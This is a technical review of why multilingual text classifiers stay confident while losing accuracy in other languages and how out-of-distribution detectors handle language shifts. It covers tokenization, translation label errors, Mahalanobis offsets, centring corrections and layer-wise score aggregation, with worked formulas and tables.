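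### Why confidence can stay high when accuracy falls

Suppose a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose also that the right answer is "follows" for both a pair of English sentences and their translation.

| Version | Follows | Neither | Contradicts | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| Translation | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0.94 | −3.07 |

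The classifier gets the translation wrong with the same confidence it had on the original text, because its top logit is still 3 above the next one. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between the logits of the known classes, not on how familiar the text is.

Each logit is $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and constant that the classification layer has learned for class $k$. If a change of language moves the vector $h$ by $\delta$, the gap between classes $j$ and $k$ changes by

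$$(w_j - w_k) \cdot \delta$$

Even a large move at right angles to $w_j - w_k$ leaves the gap unchanged, but a move along that direction can carry the text far enough over the boundary for the classifier to confidently predict the wrong class.

A simple model shows the effect across many texts. In a classifier with two classes, let $m$ be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. The prediction is right when $m$ is positive, and its confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-|m|})$. The table assumes $m$ follows a normal distribution.

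| Case | Mean of $m$ | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.5 | 3 | 93% | 93% |
| Lower mean, same spread | 2.25 | 3 | 77% | 87% |
| Every margin halved | 2.25 | 1.5 | 93% | 86% |

When the average evidence for the right class weakens but the spread stays the same, accuracy falls by 16 points and confidence by only 6. This resembles the results for the question-answering encoders and the 25 open-weight decision models, whose accuracy fell about twice as fast as their confidence. If every margin shrinks instead, accuracy stays the same and the classifier becomes underconfident, which could explain why the commercial models that Yao and colleagues tested accepted fewer correct answers outside English.

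### Unequal pre-training data

An encoder pre-trained on little text in a language has seen fewer of that language's words, and each in fewer contexts. Its vectors may then separate meanings less clearly, which weakens the evidence for the right class. The classification layer still applies the weights it learned from English vectors, so confidence does not necessarily fall when the evidence is weaker.

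Developers partly offset the imbalance by sampling small languages more often. If a language makes up a share $p_i$ of the text, its share of the training examples becomes

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

*Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026), a study of tokenizers, uses this method with $\alpha = 0.3$ and notes that mBERT and XLM-R also give small languages extra weight. If one language has 1,000 times as much text as another, this setting reduces the ratio in the training samples to about 8 to 1. The encoder then trains on each text in the smaller language about 125 times as often as on each text in the larger one, but the repetition adds no new words or topics.

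Languages also share the encoder's parameters. As the number of languages grows, an encoder needs more parameters to handle each one equally well, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. *Taxi1500* (Ma, Imani and colleagues, 2023) describes XLM-R's larger size as a way to reduce this problem. The base version has 270 million parameters and the large version has 550 million. If competition for parameters were the main cause of miscalibration, the large version should be better calibrated, but Yang and colleagues found that it was worse calibrated on XQuAD.

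The direct evidence on confidence is correlational. Ahuja and colleagues found larger calibration errors in languages with less pre-training text, which also tend to be less like English. Experiments that change the encoder or its data have mostly measured accuracy. *MERLIN* (2025), which connects a multilingual encoder to a language model, compares four encoders while keeping the rest of the system the same. On sentence pairs in African languages, the system averaged 55.6% accuracy with an encoder from the translation model NLLB, more than 30 points higher than with the better of two mT5 encoders.

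That gap overstates the benefit of broader pre-training. The mT5 systems must have scored below 26%, which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three classes, so they probably often failed to produce a valid label. On mathematics problems, NLLB was only two points ahead of the larger mT5 encoder, which beat it in English, French and Swahili. The encoders also differ in more than their data, since NLLB learned from translations.

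Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *mmBERT* that the pre-training mix matters. They pre-trained an encoder on 3 trillion tokens in over 1,800 languages, but held back more than 1,700 low-resource languages until the final phase. Adding these languages greatly improved performance in them, even though the phase was short. The encoder outperformed older ones at classification and retrieval in both high- and low-resource languages. These results make its calibration worth testing, but they don't show whether its confidence is more reliable.

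Broader language coverage doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, the language model LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6 points in English and 23.1 on average in other languages. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their training data.

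### How the encoder splits words

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the encoder learns a starting vector for each piece. Languages with little text in the tokenizer's training data have fewer whole words in the vocabulary, so the encoder has to combine several pieces to represent their words. Some of these pieces are rare or shared with unrelated words in other languages. If the encoder combines them badly, the final vector carries less information about meaning, and the margin between classes may shrink or change sign.

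Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, use the sentence "I eat rice", which is "Ina cin shinkafa" in Hausa. A tokenizer built mainly from English text might split the two versions like this:

| Language | Pieces | Number |
|---|---|---|
| English | I · eat · rice | 3 |
| Hausa | In · a · ci · n · shin · ka · fa | 7 |

Three of the Hausa pieces, "in", "a" and "shin", are also English words with unrelated meanings. Their starting vectors would mostly reflect English usage, and the encoder would have to use the context to correct for this.

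Some tokenizers make the problem worse before they learn any vocabulary, because they cut the text wherever a run of letters ends. Unicode classifies many vowel signs in Indian scripts as marks, not letters. The Hindi word हिन्दी has three letters and three marks, so these tokenizers cut it into six pieces. More Hindi training text can't help, because the tokenizer never joins pieces across a cut. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) examines this limit and notes that OpenAI's o200k tokenizer already avoids it by treating marks as parts of words.

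Al Kautsar and Koto tested the effect of tokenization by training two encoders from scratch on the same text in 13 low-resource languages. One encoder used a shared tokenizer, while the other used a separate tokenizer for each language and, where possible, gave words with the same meaning the same starting vector. The separate tokenizers reduced the average number of pieces per word from 1.89 to 1.57. The number fell from 2.61 to 1.83 in Tigrinya and from 1.38 to 1.33 in Hausa, which had the most training text.

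The gains in classification were small. With all the labelled data, average F1 rose from 62.2 to 63.2. F1 rose by 2.0 points on emotions in Ethiopian languages, but hardly changed on sentiment and hate speech. With 10% or 1% of the labelled data, the encoder with separate tokenizers was about 0.8 points worse on the Ethiopian dataset.

This experiment doesn't test word splitting alone, because the second encoder also shared vectors between translations, received an extra signal for each language, and trained at twice the learning rate. F1 doesn't show whether confidence improved.

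The number of pieces per word can also be misleading. *TokEval* (2026) scores language models with different tokenizers by the number of bits they need to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. On a test set of 215 languages, 184 of them absent from the training data, models whose tokenizers split words into more pieces tended to score better (a correlation of −0.57). The association reversed when the test focused on languages in the training data. One possible explanation is that a model handles an unknown language better when the tokenizer breaks it into single bytes, which were in its training data.

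With any tokenizer, some languages, such as Tamil and Bengali, also have much worse scores than German or Spanish. A correlation across languages therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from word splitting. For Thai and other languages written without spaces between words, the number of pieces per word isn't defined.

### The languages in the labelled data

Fine-tuning sets the boundary between classes where it best separates the labelled examples. If all the examples are in English, the boundary may be in the wrong place for the vectors of Chinese texts. Training also increases the margins on the English examples. Because all languages share the classification layer, training can also increase confidence on texts in other languages without making the predictions more accurate.

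Telling machine-written text from human text is a useful task for testing this. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DETECTRL-X*, built a benchmark with the same number of texts from each of eight languages, six domains and four language models. They fine-tuned a multilingual encoder, mDeBERTa, separately on each language and tested each resulting model on all eight.

With two classes, human and machine, F1 was at least 93.4 for every combination of languages. Wu and colleagues then added a third class of texts that a person wrote and a language model polished, expanded or condensed. This class is hard to distinguish from fully machine-written text. The two are almost equally predictable to a language model, with an average log-probability per token of about −1.83 for both machine-written and polished texts, compared with −2.24 for human ones.

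The table shows F1 with three classes. The last two columns average the seven results in which the training and test languages differ.

| Language | Trained and tested in it | Trained in it, tested in others | Trained in others, tested in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| French | 96.2 | 81.7 | 73.5 |
| Portuguese | 96.1 | 83.8 | 74.4 |
| Spanish | 95.5 | 82.1 | 67.8 |
| Arabic | 95.2 | 59.7 | 83.6 |
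| German | 93.5 | 75.2 | 72.4 |
| Chinese | 93.3 | 52.7 | 66.1 |
| Russian | 92.3 | 72.3 | 70.1 |

Average F1 is 95.0 when the training and test languages match, with less than 6 points between the best and worst languages, but it falls to 73.6 when they don't match. The encoder and tokenizer are the same throughout, so pre-training and word splitting alone can't explain such a large drop.

How well a detector transfers between two languages depends on the direction, most clearly with Arabic. Detectors trained in other languages did better on Arabic than on any other test language, but detectors trained on Arabic did badly on other languages. A detector trained on Spanish had an F1 of 87.5 on Arabic, while one trained on Arabic had an F1 of 54.4 on Spanish. The distance between two languages is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. The training texts must also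 affect how well a detector transfers.

A change of domain lowered F1 nearly as much as a change of language. With three classes, leaderboard F1 fell from 96.8 to 79.2 on unseen domains and to 76.3 on unseen languages.

Wu and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold, set to give 1% false positives on the training texts. F1 doesn't measure confidence, but comparing it at the two thresholds can show whether the scores have shifted. A two-class detector trained on Russian had an F1 of 93.4 on Spanish with the ordinary threshold but 59.1 with the strict one, which gave 99.5 on Russian. The detector could therefore still separate most of the Spanish texts, but their scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

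Scores can also shift between languages without fine-tuning. Some detectors flag a text as machine-written if a language model assigns it a high probability. In English, the average log-probability was −2.48 for human texts and −2.11 for machine-written ones, while in Chinese it was −2.47 and −2.26. If the scores follow normal distributions, a threshold of −2.32 catches about 71% of machine-written texts in English but only 55% in Chinese.

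### More English or more languages?

An earlier benchmark separates the effect of the number of training languages from the effect of the amount of training data. For *MULTITuDE*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) collected news articles in 11 languages and had eight language models write their own versions from the headlines. They fine-tuned several multilingual encoders on English alone, on three times as much English, or on English, Spanish and Russian together. The table gives average F1, including an average over the eight languages not in any training set.

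| Training texts | English | Eight unseen languages | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Three times as much English | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| English, Spanish and Russian | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The last two training sets are about the same size, so the difference in F1 between them comes from the choice of languages, not the number of texts. This is the strongest evidence that the languages of the labelled data matter, although F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 does not measure calibration.

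Macko and colleagues also concluded that English is a poor default for training, because detectors trained on Spanish did better in most other languages, including German and Dutch. In the newer benchmark, however, English transferred almost as well as Spanish and much better than Chinese or Arabic. How well English transfers may depend on the texts and language models in each benchmark.

Later results suggest that training on varied texts in many languages can nearly remove the differences between languages. Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a baseline detector on news and social-media texts in many languages. Its AUROC on news was at least 0.98 in all 22 test languages. On social media it was between 0.96 and 0.99 in 19 languages, but lower in the three that had too little social-media training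 text. In Scottish Gaelic, one of the three, AUROC was 0.99 on news and 0.87 on social media, so the language itself didn't cause the lower score.

Before attributing a drop on a new multilingual test set to language, researchers need to check whether a similar drop occurs without a change of language. In the shared task *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual baseline built on XLM-R fell from an F1 of 94.8 on development data to 74.2 on a test set with several unseen languages. But an English-only baseline also fell, from 95.9 to 73.4 on its own test set. New domains and text from new language models could explain both drops.

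The most direct experiment on confidence itself used larger language models. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on two benchmarks, one with 29 languages and one with 42, before and after training them to follow instructions in high-resource languages. Confidence rose significantly even in low-resource languages, while accuracy there improved little or not at all. Label smoothing kept the models better calibrated in all languages. Ahuja and colleagues had already found label smoothing useful for encoders, which supports the idea that fine-tuning increases confidence across languages.

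Labelled examples in the target language can't always make up for a weak base model. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* found that some of Qwen3.8's losses in Tamil remained even with such examples. Pre-training probably limits what fine-tuning can repair.

### Translation errors that look like overconfidence

Researchers build many multilingual test sets by having labelled English items translated and keeping the English labels. If the translation changes the meaning, the label may no longer fit. For example, "She has left" doesn't follow from "She has probably left". If a translator drops "probably", it does follow, but the test still counts "follows" as the wrong answer.

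This can create apparent overconfidence in a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose the classifier is right about 80% of the translated texts in a three-class test and has an average confidence of 80%. If 10% of the labels no longer fit, its measured accuracy is about

$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.73$$

The second term covers cases where the classifier's mistake happens to match the outdated label. The classifier appears overconfident by 7 points, although its confidence is appropriate for the texts it received. Temperature scaling on such data would make it underconfident on correctly labelled texts.

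XNLI is vulnerable to translation errors because its labels depend on the exact relation between two sentences, and its English sentences were translated into 14 languages through a crowdsourcing platform. It is also one of the tasks on which confidence scores have deteriorated most outside English, whereas they have held up well on topic classification. Translation errors could explain this pattern, but so could the task being harder for the models in other languages.

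*Taxi1500* extends this approach to more than 1,500 languages. Ma and colleagues paid US workers to assign one of six topics to each of 1,077 English Bible verses, then copied the labels to the same verses in the other languages. The workers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their disagreements make the labels noisier in every language, but only translation errors or differences between Bible editions can make one language look worse than another.

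To measure how much translation errors matter, researchers would have to ask native speakers to relabel the translated items without seeing the English. The existing evidence is less direct. The models that Du and colleagues tested did better on a language model's translations than on human ones, and errors in the human translations are one possible reason.

But translation errors can't be the whole explanation. Benchmarks of machine-written text label each text by how it was produced, so the labels don't depend on translation, yet the detectors still lost much of their F1 in unseen languages. Yao and colleagues also found large gaps in coverage on requests that native speakers wrote in African languages.

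## Should text in a new language count as out-of-distribution?

A change of language is easy to detect but often harmless, so a detector that flags it may hold back many texts that the classifier would have sorted correctly. In a simple model of a detector fitted on English, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of 768 dimensions raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 53%. Giving the detector a separate average for each language removes a constant shift and takes only about 100 unlabelled texts per language. This correction doesn't show whether the classifier works in that language, and an operator needs labelled examples to find out.

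### Detectable shifts that do no harm

The MILTOOD-C benchmark leaves out changes of language because they were easy to detect. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* gives this reason in a footnote, without reporting figures or naming the encoders. The encoder affects whether a detector should flag text in a new language. If the classifier is built on an English encoder, it can process little German, so the detector is right to flag German text. But a classifier built on mBERT or XLM-R may sort the same text correctly by zero-shot transfer, in which case the flag is a false alarm.

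Such false alarms could be common. In Ahuja and colleagues' zero-shot tests, XLM-R classified about 75% of non-English XNLI items correctly. A detector that flagged every non-English item would therefore hold back about three correct predictions for every error.

A change of language resembles a background shift, because a faithful translation changes the wording but not the correct label. In the English experiments of *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, background shifts were easy to detect whether or not they reduced accuracy. A classifier fine-tuned on film reviews had an accuracy of 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of local businesses. Another classifier, fine-tuned on SNLI, fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 67.5% on RTE. The score based on a language model detected the harmless shift slightly better than the harmful one, with an AUROC of 0.99 compared with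 0.95.

### What multilingual encoders share between languages

Researchers often describe the vector of a text with content $c$ in language $\ell$ as a sum:

$$h_{c,\ell} = m + a_c + d_\ell + e_{c,\ell}$$

Here $m$ is the average of all vectors, $a_c$ depends only on the content, and $d_\ell$ is an offset shared by all texts in language $\ell$. The last term, $e_{c,\ell}$, is the remainder.

In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) measured the size of each part in the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model, using 101 basic words in 135 languages. When the encoder processed each word by itself, content explained 44.7% of the variation between vectors, the language offset explained 25.7%, and the last term accounted for the remaining 29.6%. When Mathewson put the same words into an English sentence, the offset's share dropped to 3.8%. The offset therefore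 depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word's own language.

mBERT and XLM-R have a similar structure. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a sentence's vector which of 73 languages it was in. It was right 96% of the time with mBERT and 95% with XLM-R. After the researchers had subtracted each language's average vector, it was still right about 85% of the time, so a constant offset is only part of what distinguishes languages.

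After this subtraction, the vectors seem fairly similar across languages. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, examined XLM-R's vectors for words and word pieces in 88 languages. For the median language, 335 directions out of a possible 768 held most of the variation in its vectors. In layers 6 to 11, the remaining differences between two languages were on average no larger than those produced by rotating one language's directions by five degrees, or by scaling each axis up or down by a factor of 1.6. These results may overstate the similarity, since 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European and only two are African.

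Chang and colleagues also showed that the offset affects the model's predictions. They moved vectors from one language's average to another's and kept only the variation typical of the second language. The share of XLM-R's predicted words that belonged to the second language rose from 10% to 47%.

Encoders also use their dimensions very unevenly. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) found that two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 in XLM-R's eighth layer, and that a single dimension contributed 0.77 of this. With such a dimension, a detector based on cosine similarity can rate almost any two texts as similar. Mahalanobis distance is less vulnerable because it first subtracts the mean embedding, which cancels any value that all texts share.

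The unevenness varies by language. In mBERT's last layer, the average similarity between random sentences was 0.49 in English, 0.65 in Arabic and 0.69 in Swahili, and it tended to be higher for languages with less pre-training text. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) tested whether languages share the same dominant directions by removing directions found in English from the vectors of other languages and checking how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings. For Spanish–English sentence pairs, the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.44, close to the 0.46 reached with directions found separately for each language. For pairs of Arabic sentences, the English directions raised it only from 0.52 to 0.53, while Arabic ones raised it to 0.64. A correction learned from English may thus work well in Spanish but hardly at all in Arabic.

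### How an offset changes the Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a detector has an average $\mu$ and covariance $S$ fitted on English vectors with $p$ dimensions. Suppose also that vectors in another language vary in the same way but that their average is $\mu + d$. Such a vector behaves like an English vector $h$ with $d$ added, so its expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h + d - \mu)^\top S^{-1} (h + d - \mu)\big] = p + 2\,d^\top S^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[h - \mu] + d^\top S^{-1} d$$

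The middle term is zero because English vectors average $\mu$. The expected distance therefore rises from $p$ to $p + d^\top S^{-1} d$.

If text in another language is offset from English by $\delta$ standard deviations in each of $p$ independent dimensions, its average squared Mahalanobis distance is higher by $p\delta^2$. With 768 dimensions and an offset of 0.3, the increase is 69. This is small relative to the English average of 768 but large relative to the standard deviation of the English distances, which is only $\sqrt{2p}$, or about 39, if the vectors follow a normal distribution. A threshold that 5% of English texts exceed is then about 834, which is below the other language's average of 837.

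| Offset per dimension (standard deviations) | Rise in expected distance | Valid texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 31 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 69 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 123 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 192 | over 99% |

The effect comes from many small shifts adding up. In a single dimension, an offset of 0.3 standard deviations would raise false alarms only from 5% to 6%. A two-class classifier is roughly like this one-dimensional case, because its prediction depends on one direction in the space. An evenly spread offset moves texts by only about 0.3 standard deviations along that direction, so most predictions stay the same while the detector flags half the texts. Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, improved zero-shot classification by training classifiers to tolerate noise in the vectors, which also suggests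 that good transfer doesn't require precise alignment between languages.

The percentages in the table are based on the assumptions that the vectors are normally distributed, there is a single class, and the developer knows the average and covariance exactly. With several classes, the detector takes the distance to the nearest class, so an offset towards another class could cause it to flag fewer valid texts. The percentages also depend on the number of dimensions. If the detector used only 335 independent directions, it would flag about 31% of valid texts at an offset of 0.3 and about 62% at an offset of 0.4.

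The direction of the offset can matter even more than its length, because $S^{-1}$ magnifies shifts in directions where English texts hardly vary. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a space constructed for a proof, in which each vector has one part for the content and another for the language. Every language has the same relations between concepts, translations stay close together, and 7,000 languages need as few as 30 extra dimensions. A classifier that used only the content part would work equally well in all of them. But English texts would all have the same language part, so their variance there would be zero and $S$ would have no inverse. Adding a small constant to the variances would fix this, but it would also put every text in another language extremely far from English. A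 detector could then identify all of these texts, even though the change of language did not harm the classifier.

Offsets of the size in the table are realistic. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) uses the encoder multilingual-e5-large-instruct to compare the average vector of 10,000 English Wikipedia sentences with an average over ten languages. Their cosine similarity is 0.973, and the paper concludes that the average is mostly a property of the model, not the language. But the remaining difference could still be large for a Mahalanobis detector. The averages have lengths of 0.849 and 0.843, so they are 0.20 apart. If each sentence vector has length 1, the English vectors have a total variance of 1 − 0.849², or 0.28. If this variance and the difference between the averages are both spread evenly over the encoder's 1,024 dimensions, the averages differ by about 0.37 standard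 deviations in each dimension. That is enough for the detector to flag about 90% of valid texts from a language with the second average. Part of the difference may come from topics, because Wikipedia editions don't all cover the same subjects.

### Centring and refitting for each language

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts each language's average from its vectors and needs no labels or translations. Libovický and colleagues tested it by searching for the translation of a sentence among 3,000 candidates. Centring raised XLM-R's accuracy from 88% to 92%. A linear mapping into the English space, fitted on a few thousand translated sentences, raised it to nearly 100%.

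An average calculated from $n$ texts is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations in each dimension, and this error affects the detector like any other offset. By the table above, 100 texts would give a false alarm rate of about 7% and 25 texts about 19%, if the language has the same covariance as English. The texts also need to resemble those the system should accept. If a developer centres on German news, the correction for German complaints will include the difference between news and complaints. If the developer uses live messages and many of them are about an unfamiliar product, centring will hide part of the change the detector should flag.

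*SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the offset from translations instead, which keeps the topics the same. It averages the difference between the vectors of 533,000 passages and those of their English versions, then subtracts that average from the vectors of documents in a multilingual search index. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, multilingual-e5-large improved from 0.633 to 0.737 but bge-m3 only from 0.715 to 0.717, so a developer can't assume that subtracting the offset will help one encoder as much as another.

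Centring does not correct differences in spread, and even small differences can matter. If the variances in another language were 10% larger than in English, the expected distance would rise by 77 and about 60% of valid texts would exceed the English threshold, even with no offset. If they were 10% smaller, there would be almost no false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar texts.

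A separate covariance for each language fixes this in principle, but it needs far more data. With 768 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the developer has more than 768 texts. Even with 10,000 normally distributed texts, new texts would be about 8% further from the average than the texts used for fitting. The threshold has to come from other texts in the same language, because a developer who set it on the fitting texts would flag about half of new valid texts.

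A compromise is to rescale each dimension separately and ignore how the dimensions vary together. *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (Zhao, Eger and colleagues, 2020) did this using the average and variance of batches of eight texts. Together, this rescaling and a realignment of the languages based on translated sentences improved XNLI results by an average of 7.6 points for mBERT and 2.8 for XLM-R. A live system that receives one message at a time has no such batch, so it would need stored averages and variances for each language.

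These studies measured search or classification, so they don't show how much any correction would improve an OOD detector.

### Removing language directions or translating first

Another approach is to remove the directions in which languages differ. *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (2021) finds the main directions of each language's vectors separately and removes them. The weakness is that these directions may also carry meaning.

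Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, consider all the languages together. They average the representations of 10,000 sentences in each language and remove only the directions in which these averages differ, which is at most three directions for four languages. In a translation search covering 36 languages, XLM-R's accuracy was 57.7% without correction, 61.1% with centring, 62.8% with the best version of the earlier method that they list and 65.1% with theirs. An encoder trained on translated sentences gained almost nothing because its languages were already well aligned.

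For a detector, the main advantage of this method is that it removes the same directions from every text, so the system doesn't need to know a text's language. But a language missing from the sample may keep part of its offset, and the detector can no longer flag unfamiliar content that differs only in the removed directions. Xie and colleagues found that these directions contain a lot of information about syntax, so removing them could matter for a task such as recognising ungrammatical sentences.

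An operator can also translate each text into English and then use the English classifier and detector unchanged. This avoids the offset between languages, but translated English may differ from the English in the training data, and a fluent mistranslation can make an unfamiliar request look ordinary. Some differences remain even when the translation is correct. *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023) tested how well classifiers interpret figures of speech in seven languages. Translating the texts into English closed less than half of the gap to English accuracy in every language except Swahili. The researchers attribute the remaining gap mainly to figures of speech that differ between cultures, though translation errors may account for some of it.

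### Short, mixed-language and dialect text

Centring and refitting both depend on identifying the language, which is harder for short messages. The classifier that Libovický and colleagues trained got 4% to 5% of sentences of at least 20 characters wrong, and many customer messages are shorter. Confusing two related languages should do less harm than confusing unrelated ones, because related languages tend to have similar averages.

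Some sentences have no single correct language label. For example, "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is valid in both Spanish and Portuguese. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, collected 70 such sentences and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. In most layers, the sentences' vectors fell between the Spanish and Portuguese clusters, usually closer to the Spanish one. Subtracting either language's average vector would leave part of an offset.

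Mixed-language messages cause a similar problem. Suppose a language has an offset of 0.4 standard deviations per dimension, and a message that is half English has half that offset. Without a correction, the detector would flag about 19% of such messages. Subtracting the full offset would shift them equally far in the opposite direction, so the detector would still flag about 19%. Mathewson's results suggest that the error from subtracting the full offset could be larger for a single foreign word in an English sentence, because its offset nearly disappears.

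| Correction | Short text | Mixed-language text | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | May subtract the wrong average | Subtracts too much or too little | Uses the standard language's average |
| Separate average and covariance | Same risk, and short texts may vary more | Fits neither language | Needs a large sample of the dialect |
| Removing directions | Doesn't need to identify the language | Removes any share of a known offset | May leave part of the dialect's offset |
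| Translating first | May lack the context for a correct translation | May mistranslate words from the second language | Depends on how well the translator knows the dialect |

Removing directions seems best for mixed-language text if both languages were in the sample. For dialects, every method needs texts in that dialect. A label such as "Arabic" may cover both standard Arabic and Moroccan Arabic, so an average based mostly on standard texts could leave many Moroccan Arabic messages flagged as out-of-distribution.

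### Flag every untested language, or only what the classifier can't handle?

One policy is to flag text in every language in which nobody has tested the classifier, because confidence scores may not show that a classifier is failing, as when Vangala and Navya's classifier labelled Oromo tweets almost at random. Centring could make such failures harder to detect by removing the offset that would have revealed the unfamiliar language. The detector could then pass a text for which the classifier's confident prediction is no better than a guess. The policy also doesn't require an OOD detector. A language identifier and a list of tested languages would be enough, and the identifier's errors would be easier to understand than those of a detector that measures distance in 768 dimensions.

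The alternative is to flag only content that the classifier can't handle. The MILTOOD-C paper warns that a detector can remove texts the classifier would have handled well, and in a new language these could be most of the texts. The resulting delays would fall on speakers of the languages that developers test last. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a classifier performs well under a background shift, adapting it may be better than detecting the shift. They also argue that abstaining can be the better choice in areas such as healthcare, where errors have serious consequences.

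The choice depends on accuracy and on the cost of an error. If the classifier is right with probability $a$, an error costs $k$ and a review by a person costs $r$, then sending every text to a person is cheaper when

$$(1 - a)\,k > r$$

This assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes. At 75% accuracy, reviewing everything is worthwhile if an error costs more than four times as much as a review. At 95%, an error has to cost more than 20 times as much. In an untested language the operator doesn't know $a$, and neither the offset nor the classifier's confidence is a reliable substitute.

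Flagging text in untested languages is therefore the safer default when errors have serious consequences, but it should be temporary. Once labelled examples show that the classifier works in a language, the language itself is no longer a reason to flag a text. The operator can then correct the detector for that language's offset and use it to look for unfamiliar content.

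## Does reading all layers of the encoder make detection steadier across languages?

Combining scores from every layer probably makes some detectors steadier across languages, but the most impressive published results are unreliable. On MILTOOD-C, one combination of Mahalanobis distances has an average AUROC of 0.95 in English, 0.88 in French, 0.85 in Spanish and 0.90 in German, while the energy score falls from 0.86 in English to 0.55 in German. A combination of cosine scores has an average AUROC of 0.98 in English and 1.00 in the other three languages, but the same paper reports 0.51 for what should be the same detector. Studies of large language models have also found useful information about confidence before the last layer, but they tested for wrong answers rather than unfamiliar texts.

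### The best layer changes with the data

In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues show that the last layer, which detectors usually use, is rarely the best one. They fine-tuned a classifier on SST-2 film reviews and tested Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and data depth at each of its twelve layers, using four other English datasets as OOD texts. AUROC varied widely between layers, and the best layer depended on the OOD dataset.

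Fine-tuning may explain this. It trains the last layer to separate the known classes, so a feature that would show that a text is unfamiliar, such as its style, may remain only in an earlier layer.

Darrin and colleagues picked the best layer for each test after seeing the results, to find out how much a better choice of layer could improve detection. The average AUROC was 0.97 with cosine similarity, 0.95 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.90 with depth. An operator can't choose a layer this way without examples of the OOD texts. The paper has no layer-by-layer results for French, Spanish or German, so it's unclear whether the best layer also changes with the language.

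The problem may be specific to text. In a similar experiment with an image classifier, the last layer was usually the best one.

### How the method combines the layers

The method doesn't choose a layer. It scores a text at all of them and checks whether the resulting list of scores is unusual. With Mahalanobis distance, it works as follows:

1. Compute the new text's distance to each class at each layer. With twelve layers and two classes, this gives two lists of twelve distances, which can be called profiles.
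2. Compute profiles for the training texts in the same way, and store each one under the text's own class.
3. For each class, use a second detector to measure how unusual the new profile is compared with the stored ones.
4. Take the lowest result over the classes as the anomaly score, because a familiar text only has to resemble one class.

If $s_{\ell,c}(x)$ is the distance to class $c$ at layer $\ell$, and $A_c$ is the second detector for that class, the final score is

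$$s(x) = \min_c A_c\big(s_{1,c}(x), \dots, s_{L,c}(x)\big)$$

Suppose an encoder has three layers, and the training texts of a class typically score about 10, 20 and 30 across them. A text with scores of 10, 32 and 30 looks normal at the last layer but not at the middle one. A text with scores of 18, 20 and 22 has the usual average but a clearly different profile. A second detector fitted on the stored profiles can detect both.

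One such detector is an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees. Each tree picks a layer at random, splits the stored profiles at a random score for that layer, and repeats this within each group. An unusual profile ends up alone, or nearly alone, after a few splits, while a typical one takes many because it resembles many others. The anomaly score depends on the average number of splits over all the trees.

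The second detector can also use depth, which measures how central a profile is among the stored ones. Darrin and colleagues also tried Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a profile with the density around its neighbours. None of these methods needs OOD examples.

The extra computing time is small, about 1 millisecond per text for an isolation forest. Memory can be a bigger problem. A detector that stores a separate covariance matrix for each combination of layer and class needs 924 matrices for twelve layers and 77 classes. For vectors with 768 dimensions, that is about 273 million distinct numbers, roughly as many as the base version of XLM-R has parameters.

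### The second detector matters as much as the layers

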